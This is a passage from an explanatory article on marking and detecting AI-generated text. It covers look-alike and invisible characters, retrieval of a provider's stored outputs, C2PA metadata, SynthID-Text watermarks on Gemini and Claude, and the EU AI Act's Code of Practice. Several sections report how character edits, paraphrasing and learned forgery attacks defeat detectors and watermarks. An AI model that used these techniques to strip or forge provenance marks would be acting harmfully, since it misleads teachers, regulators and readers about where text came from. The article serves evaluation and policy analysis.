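| RADAR | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
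| RoBERTa, trained on ChatGPT text | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two trained classifiers always err toward "human", but the probability-based detectors err in either direction. Tokenization can't fully explain this. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo have the same tokenizer, so Fast-DetectGPT receives identical tokens with either model, yet look-alike characters make it miss most AI text with one and flag most human text as AI with the other. A stronger scoring model doesn't solve the problem. With a pair of Falcon models, Fast-DetectGPT was more accurate on unedited text but flagged 99.9% of human documents containing zero-width spaces.

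Spaces inserted between letters can make text look machine-written, probably because they are so regular. When a space follows every letter, a language model soon predicts each one with near certainty. A long run of these predictable tokens lowers the text's average surprisal, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

Testing edits on AI text alone can make a detector look better than it is. When zero-width spaces were added only to the AI text, the AUC of the average log-probability rose from 0.75 to almost 1, but when they were added to the human text too, it was 0.58. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) presents a detector that shuffles a text and measures how its perplexity changes. It missed 0.6% of RAID's AI texts with look-alike characters, while Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT each missed 97.9%. The human texts in that test were unedited, so the result may overstate how well the detector works.

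Lighter edits do less harm to at least one classifier. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found that a RoBERTa detector's detection rate fell from 100% to 87% when look-alike characters replaced 5% of the characters, or about 14 per text. The rate fell to 59% when 20% were replaced and was the same at 30%.

As with watermarks, cleaning the text first reverses much of this damage. In Shill and Nandi's tests on RAID, cleaning restored all nine detectors to their original detection rate on text with inserted zero-width spaces, and to between 86% and 104% of that rate on text with look-alike characters.

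### Searching a provider's past outputs

A provider that keeps its outputs can look up a suspicious text instead of judging its style. The simplest record would be a hash of each response's token list, but changing one token gives an unrelated hash. The lookup would often fail even on unedited text, since retokenizing gave different tokens for about a third of Yan and Murawaki's 200-token Llama-2 texts. Hashing the published string would avoid those failures, but the lookup would still fail if a single straight apostrophe were changed to a curly one.

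In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed searching for similar text instead. The provider compares the suspicious text with every stored response and flags it if the best match is close enough. Their more effective version finds candidates with BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, and then scores their word overlap with the suspicious text.

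This score falls gradually as the text changes. If 20 words in a 200-word text each contain a look-alike letter, the other 180 still match and the overlap is 90%. Krishna and colleagues tested paraphrases made with DIPPER at a setting that changes roughly 60% of the words and also reorders the text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the search found 97.8% of paraphrased GPT-2 answers, while a watermark detector found 55.8% and DetectGPT 7.6%. A few typing errors should therefore make little difference. But an invisible character inside every word would leave no words to match, so the provider would have to remove these characters before searching.

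Larger databases contain more chance matches. When Krishna and colleagues increased the database from one million to 15 million responses, the share of paraphrases found fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for book text and from 90.0% to 80.4% for Wikipedia text. Unaltered responses always matched. With passages of only 20 tokens, the search found less than a quarter of paraphrases. Five rounds of paraphrasing can reduce the accuracy of such a search by 75%, according to *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), though it's unclear how much of the original meaning survives.

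Storing the responses is affordable. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's responses would take up about five terabytes a month, based on two billion visits with 500 tokens each. Privacy is harder to protect, because anyone who can query the database can test whether a passage is in it, including private details that a user put in a prompt. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting access to trusted users such as teachers, limiting the number of queries, and returning only a yes or no.

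A search of one provider's logged outputs can't cover text from other providers or from models that people run on their own computers. It would also flag famous human texts that a model has recited, such as the Gettysburg Address, unless the provider checks its training data too. The European Union's code of practice on AI-generated content makes such logging optional, and the law firm PLMJ notes that logging alone doesn't meet the legal requirements.

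### Signed metadata

Metadata signed under C2PA, an industry standard for recording the origin of content, doesn't depend on tokens. The provider attaches a record called a manifest to the file, with a digital signature and a hash of the contents. Anyone can check the signature and recompute the hash from the file's bytes. But if someone copies a paragraph from the file into an email, the manifest isn't copied with it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the European code accepts a single layer of marking for free-form text for this reason. Under C2PA's guidance, a provider can keep the manifest in a separate repository, but someone who has only the copied words must still search it for the right entry.

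A newer option is to store the manifest in the text itself. *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) describes how C2PA assigns each of the 256 possible byte values to an invisible Unicode character (a variation selector). The manifest can then survive copying and pasting, although Constable and Hadley argue that using variation selectors this way violates the Unicode Standard. As with other hidden characters, a provider has to read the manifest before cleaning the text.

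If a watermark detector doesn't remove the manifest, its invisible characters become extra tokens. A 2,000-byte manifest might add 2,000 tokens, half of them green by chance, to the 200-token watermarked text from the earlier example. The expected z-score would then fall from 7.07 to 2.13.

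## What deployed watermarks show

Google and Anthropic both watermark text from their chatbots, but neither seems to have published how often its detector still finds the watermark after someone changes a few characters. The public evidence consists of the companies' descriptions, the legal standard they must meet, and tests that other researchers ran on released code.

### Which models carry a text watermark

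Google DeepMind has marked Gemini's text with SynthID-Text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. Anthropic followed in August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) confirms that the company uses a version of SynthID-Text. The company applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to Europe.

Anthropic marked its newest models first. In early November, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* still showed no text watermark for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. By early December, Anthropic had added those four and the much older Opus 3, bringing the list to 19 models. The watermark also covers Claude models that customers use through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, apparently except Opus 3.

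The European Commission lists OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, along with Google and Anthropic, as signatories to the marking rules in its code of practice. In September, when the transition period for OpenAI's older systems was still running, OpenAI's customer guide *EU AI Act* listed SynthID watermarks for images and audio but none for text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* also says OpenAI's efforts focus on images and audio. Their signatures seem to be the only public evidence that Meta, Microsoft and Mistral plan to watermark text. Meta's researchers developed TextSeal, but that doesn't show that Meta's products use it.

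### Short, factual and proofread text

Anthropic describes its watermark in terms of words, but the published SynthID-Text works on tokens, and Claude's version presumably does too.

The company acknowledges that detection works poorly on short passages, and that factual passages and code carry a weaker watermark because they leave the model fewer choices of what to write next. Comments in code are a partial exception.

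Proofreading is a harder case because Claude writes out the whole text again but chooses very little of it. Suppose a student submits a 1,000-token essay and Claude freely chooses only 20 of the tokens it returns. If the watermark is as strong as in the 200-token worked example, those 20 tokens raise the expected green count by five. The count has a standard deviation of 15.8, so the expected z is only 0.3. If Claude rewrites 400 tokens, the expected z is 6.3. A detector would miss the first essay and flag the second, even if every idea in both came from the student. A translation by Claude carries the full mark because Claude chooses every word. Anthropic therefore describes a positive result as evidence that Claude was involved at some point, and says that such a result can't distinguish writing from heavy editing.

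Anthropic says that light editing "probably won't remove the watermark completely" and that a complete rewrite will. It doesn't discuss specific edits, such as misspellings or look-alike characters. An edit that readers would barely notice, such as replacing ordinary spaces with non-breaking ones, can still change many of the tokens.

Google has described similar limits. According to Techyes (2024), Google said that SynthID-Text works on passages as short as three sentences and survives cropping and some paraphrasing, but works less well on rewritten or translated text and on answers to factual questions.

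### Sampling settings on older Claude models

Developers who use Claude through its API can change how it samples tokens. Temperature controls how often the model picks something other than the most likely token, while top-k and top-p limit the number of candidates. In early November, Anthropic warned that text from Sonnet 4.6 might not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changed any of these three settings. By early December, the warning covered Sonnet 4.6 and the five models that had just gained a watermark.

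Part of this is unavoidable, because at a temperature near zero, nearly all the candidates in SynthID-Text's knockout tournament are copies of the same token, so the key has almost no influence on the winner. A higher temperature should strengthen the watermark, yet the warning covers any non-default value. Either Anthropic is being cautious, or the watermarking software for these models depends on the default settings in some other way.

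A negative result on text from one of these models is therefore hard to interpret. Someone may have edited the text until the tokens no longer matched, or the developer's settings may have prevented the watermark from being added.

### Article 50 and the Code of Practice

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and to make them detectable as such. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The law takes into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

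The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. As Freshfields explains, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) counts text that mixes human and AI writing as AI-generated content, but excludes source code and very short outputs such as single words and image captions. It also states that a mark without a means of detecting it doesn't satisfy the law.

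The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, gives more detail on the four requirements:

| Requirement | Meaning in the Code | How to assess it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective | People can get a detection result and understand it | Assessment with users, no numerical measure |
| Reliable | The detector is accurate on unaltered content of different lengths and kinds | Error rates |
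| Robust | Performance holds up after common changes and attacks | The same error rates |
| Interoperable | People can check content across providers, whatever marks they use | One of four technical solutions by 2 February 2027 |

Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign has to show national authorities that its own measures are adequate, according to the European Commission.

The Code requires a watermark in plain text outside a file if the text is longer than 200 tokens. According to the Code, that length is enough for "at least a basic level of reliability", and the limit is expected to fall as methods improve. But the Code doesn't define a token or specify whose tokenizer to use. "Paraphrase" is two tokens in GPT-Neo's tokenizer and four in TinyLlama's, so a passage could be above the limit for one company and below it for another. In languages whose words tokenizers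 split into small pieces, 200 tokens may also contain fewer words and give the model fewer real choices of token, because the later pieces of a word are often predictable from the first.

### Robustness without a number

The Code lists typical processing that a mark should survive, including most of the changes in the experiments on character edits. The list covers look-alike characters, replaced words, inserted and deleted characters, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and printing followed by optical character recognition. Providers also have to consider deliberate removal and forgery.

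The Code sorts these changes into two main groups. In-place modifications, such as look-alike characters, change a value without moving it. Desynchronisation, such as inserting or deleting characters, changes positions. This division suits images and characters but not token-keyed watermarks, because a look-alike that splits a word into more tokens also shifts every later token. A provider that tested look-alikes only as one-for-one token replacements would underestimate the damage.

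There is no minimum detection rate for any of these changes. Until the EU endorses a benchmark, signatories test against their own benchmarks and keep documentation that authorities can request. The Code requires them to measure robustness with the same error rates they use for reliability, so Google and Anthropic should have detection rates for text with changed characters, but the Code doesn't require them to publish those rates.

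The Code also gives little detail on the false-positive rate, beyond a call for low error rates on a variety of samples. Providers could therefore claim success by very different standards. For example, one could report good robustness at a threshold that wrongly flags one human text in 20.

### Who can run the detectors

A provider whose output reaches the public must normally offer the public a free detector. The Code allows an exception for plain text because text watermarks are less reliable and could mislead people. Until better methods become the norm, providers may limit text detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations.

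Anthropic uses this exception. Its text detector is in private preview for these groups and for selected companies that have to check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access. A university can apply, but a teacher without an eligible institution can't yet check an essay with it.

The restriction also keeps most attackers from getting the detector feedback that made character edits more effective in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. But the Code weakens this protection by requiring unlimited free queries for researchers, educational organisations and the other expert groups. The rate limits it encourages against attacks therefore wouldn't stop an attacker who got hold of one of their accounts.

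The Code also allows detectors to show which parts of a text came from AI. That would help readers of documents that mix human and AI writing, but detailed scores made forgery practical in Milis and colleagues' tests. The Code encourages providers to reserve detailed results for some users, mainly to avoid confusing the others.

### Released code and live services

Google has released SynthID-Text in the software library Hugging Face Transformers, along with reference code, so independent researchers have been able to test the method on open models without access to Gemini. The results in earlier sections on wrong tokenizers, random character edits and typos all come from such tests, which used either the released code or a toolkit's version of it.

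Those tests show how the method behaves, but a live service may use a different context width, number of tournament layers, detection threshold or text cleaning, and its models may be more or less predictable. Anthropic calls its scheme "a version" of SynthID-Text and doesn't give any of these settings. In the best-known live experiment on Gemini, Google DeepMind served a watermarked model to part of the traffic and, as Anthropic recounts, found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It didn't measure whether the watermark survives publication or editing.

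Researchers at ETH Zurich have shown that an attacker can learn some watermarks by querying the model. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* reports that the researchers could remove a watermark, or forge it on human text, with over 80% success for less than $50. It describes the targets only as schemes that people had considered secure, and doesn't connect the result to SynthID-Text or Claude. In tests by Milis and colleagues, attacks of this type rarely succeeded once the context reached three tokens, and the published SynthID-Text uses four. The ETH result is therefore only weak evidence that deployed watermarks have this weakness, though it is a reason to test them for it.

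Nemecek and colleagues detected SynthID-Text in 39% of 200-token prose samples from two instruction-tuned models, at a false-positive rate of 1%. This is probably the most relevant figure for a modern chatbot. Rates for other lengths can be roughly estimated by assuming that scores are normally distributed and evidence builds up evenly. The last column also assumes a context of four tokens and typing errors in a random 5% of tokens, with each error splitting one token into three.

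| Original length in tokens | Detected, unedited | Detected, with errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 10% | 6% |
| 200 | 39% | 21% |
| 400 | 72% | 42% |
| 800 | 96% | 76% |

Fifty tokens is about three sentences, the length at which Google said its system can work. At the Code's limit of 200 tokens, a detector like this one would miss most texts even if nobody had edited them. Detection could be much better for Gemini and Claude if their detectors extract more evidence from each token, or worse if their text is more predictable. The estimate suggests that length and predictability will often matter more than a few typing errors, and that a published detection rate would mean little without the length of the texts.

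Developers often run source code through a formatter that changes white space and line breaks. The United Nations University's article suggests that this could scramble any watermark in the code. That is plausible because white space affects how a tokenizer splits text, but the claim is based on reasoning, not measurement. The legal duty is unaffected because it doesn't cover source code.

### What "interoperable" can mean

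Claude and Gemini use the same family of watermark, but a detector for one can't be expected to recognise the other's watermark. Anthropic says this is because their keys differ. A shared key wouldn't be enough if the tokenizers differ, because detection of SynthID-Text fell to chance in Wang and Li's test with the wrong tokenizer. According to Data Phoenix, developers who use Google's released code need a separate watermark for each model if their models have different tokenizers.

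The European Commission's Code doesn't ask companies to make their watermarks compatible. It asks for a common way to reach the detectors, and signatories have to adopt at least one of four solutions by 2 February 2027:

- An industry-standard interface sends a text to the relevant detectors and returns their results.
- A public "signpost" in the content shows which detector to use.
- A group of companies runs a shared detector that other signatories can join.
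- Another method achieves comparable interoperability.

The first solution avoids the tokenizer problem because each provider splits the text with its own tokenizer, which can stay secret. IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, notes that people currently have to check each system separately. A common interface would save them that work, but checking a text with many detectors requires stricter thresholds, just as trying many tokenizers does. In the estimate above, using ten detectors with a total false-positive rate of 1% would reduce detection of unedited 800-token texts from 96% to 84%. There could be many more than ten detectors. The European Commission listed 103 signatories to the marking rules in November, although many may rely on another company's model and mark.

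A signpost would reduce the number of queries, but it is hard to build for plain text. If the signpost is a watermark keyed to tokens, a reader must already have the right tokenizer to learn which one it is. Hidden characters would avoid this problem, but text cleaning deletes them. A public watermark keyed to bytes, similar to ByteMark, is another possibility, but it would weaken the company's secret watermark because both would have to share the model's limited choices. The Code says that an interoperability solution must not weaken other watermarks.

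A signpost can also break while the main watermark is still detectable. If a few changed characters destroyed the signpost, the text might never reach the detector for that watermark. The Code's first solution partly allows for this, because its interface should support signposts but need not require them.

A shared detector could hold every member's key and tokenizer, which would be convenient for users but would put many companies' secrets in one place. It could instead send each text to the members' own servers, much like the common interface. Either way, the detector would still split the text once for each tokenizer and correct for the number of tests.

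None of the three named solutions requires a shared watermark specification. A byte-keyed rule might qualify under the fourth. The Code separately encourages research on detectors that work across providers and run on a user's own device. For text, such a detector would need either every participating provider's tokenizer or a watermark that doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

The Code also requires a provider that replaces its detector to make sure the new one still recognises previously marked content. A company that changes the tokenizer in its next model therefore has to keep the old tokenizer and its matching keys, and test each unknown text with both tokenizers. Anthropic's list already spans several generations of Claude, and the company doesn't say how many tokenizers its detector uses.
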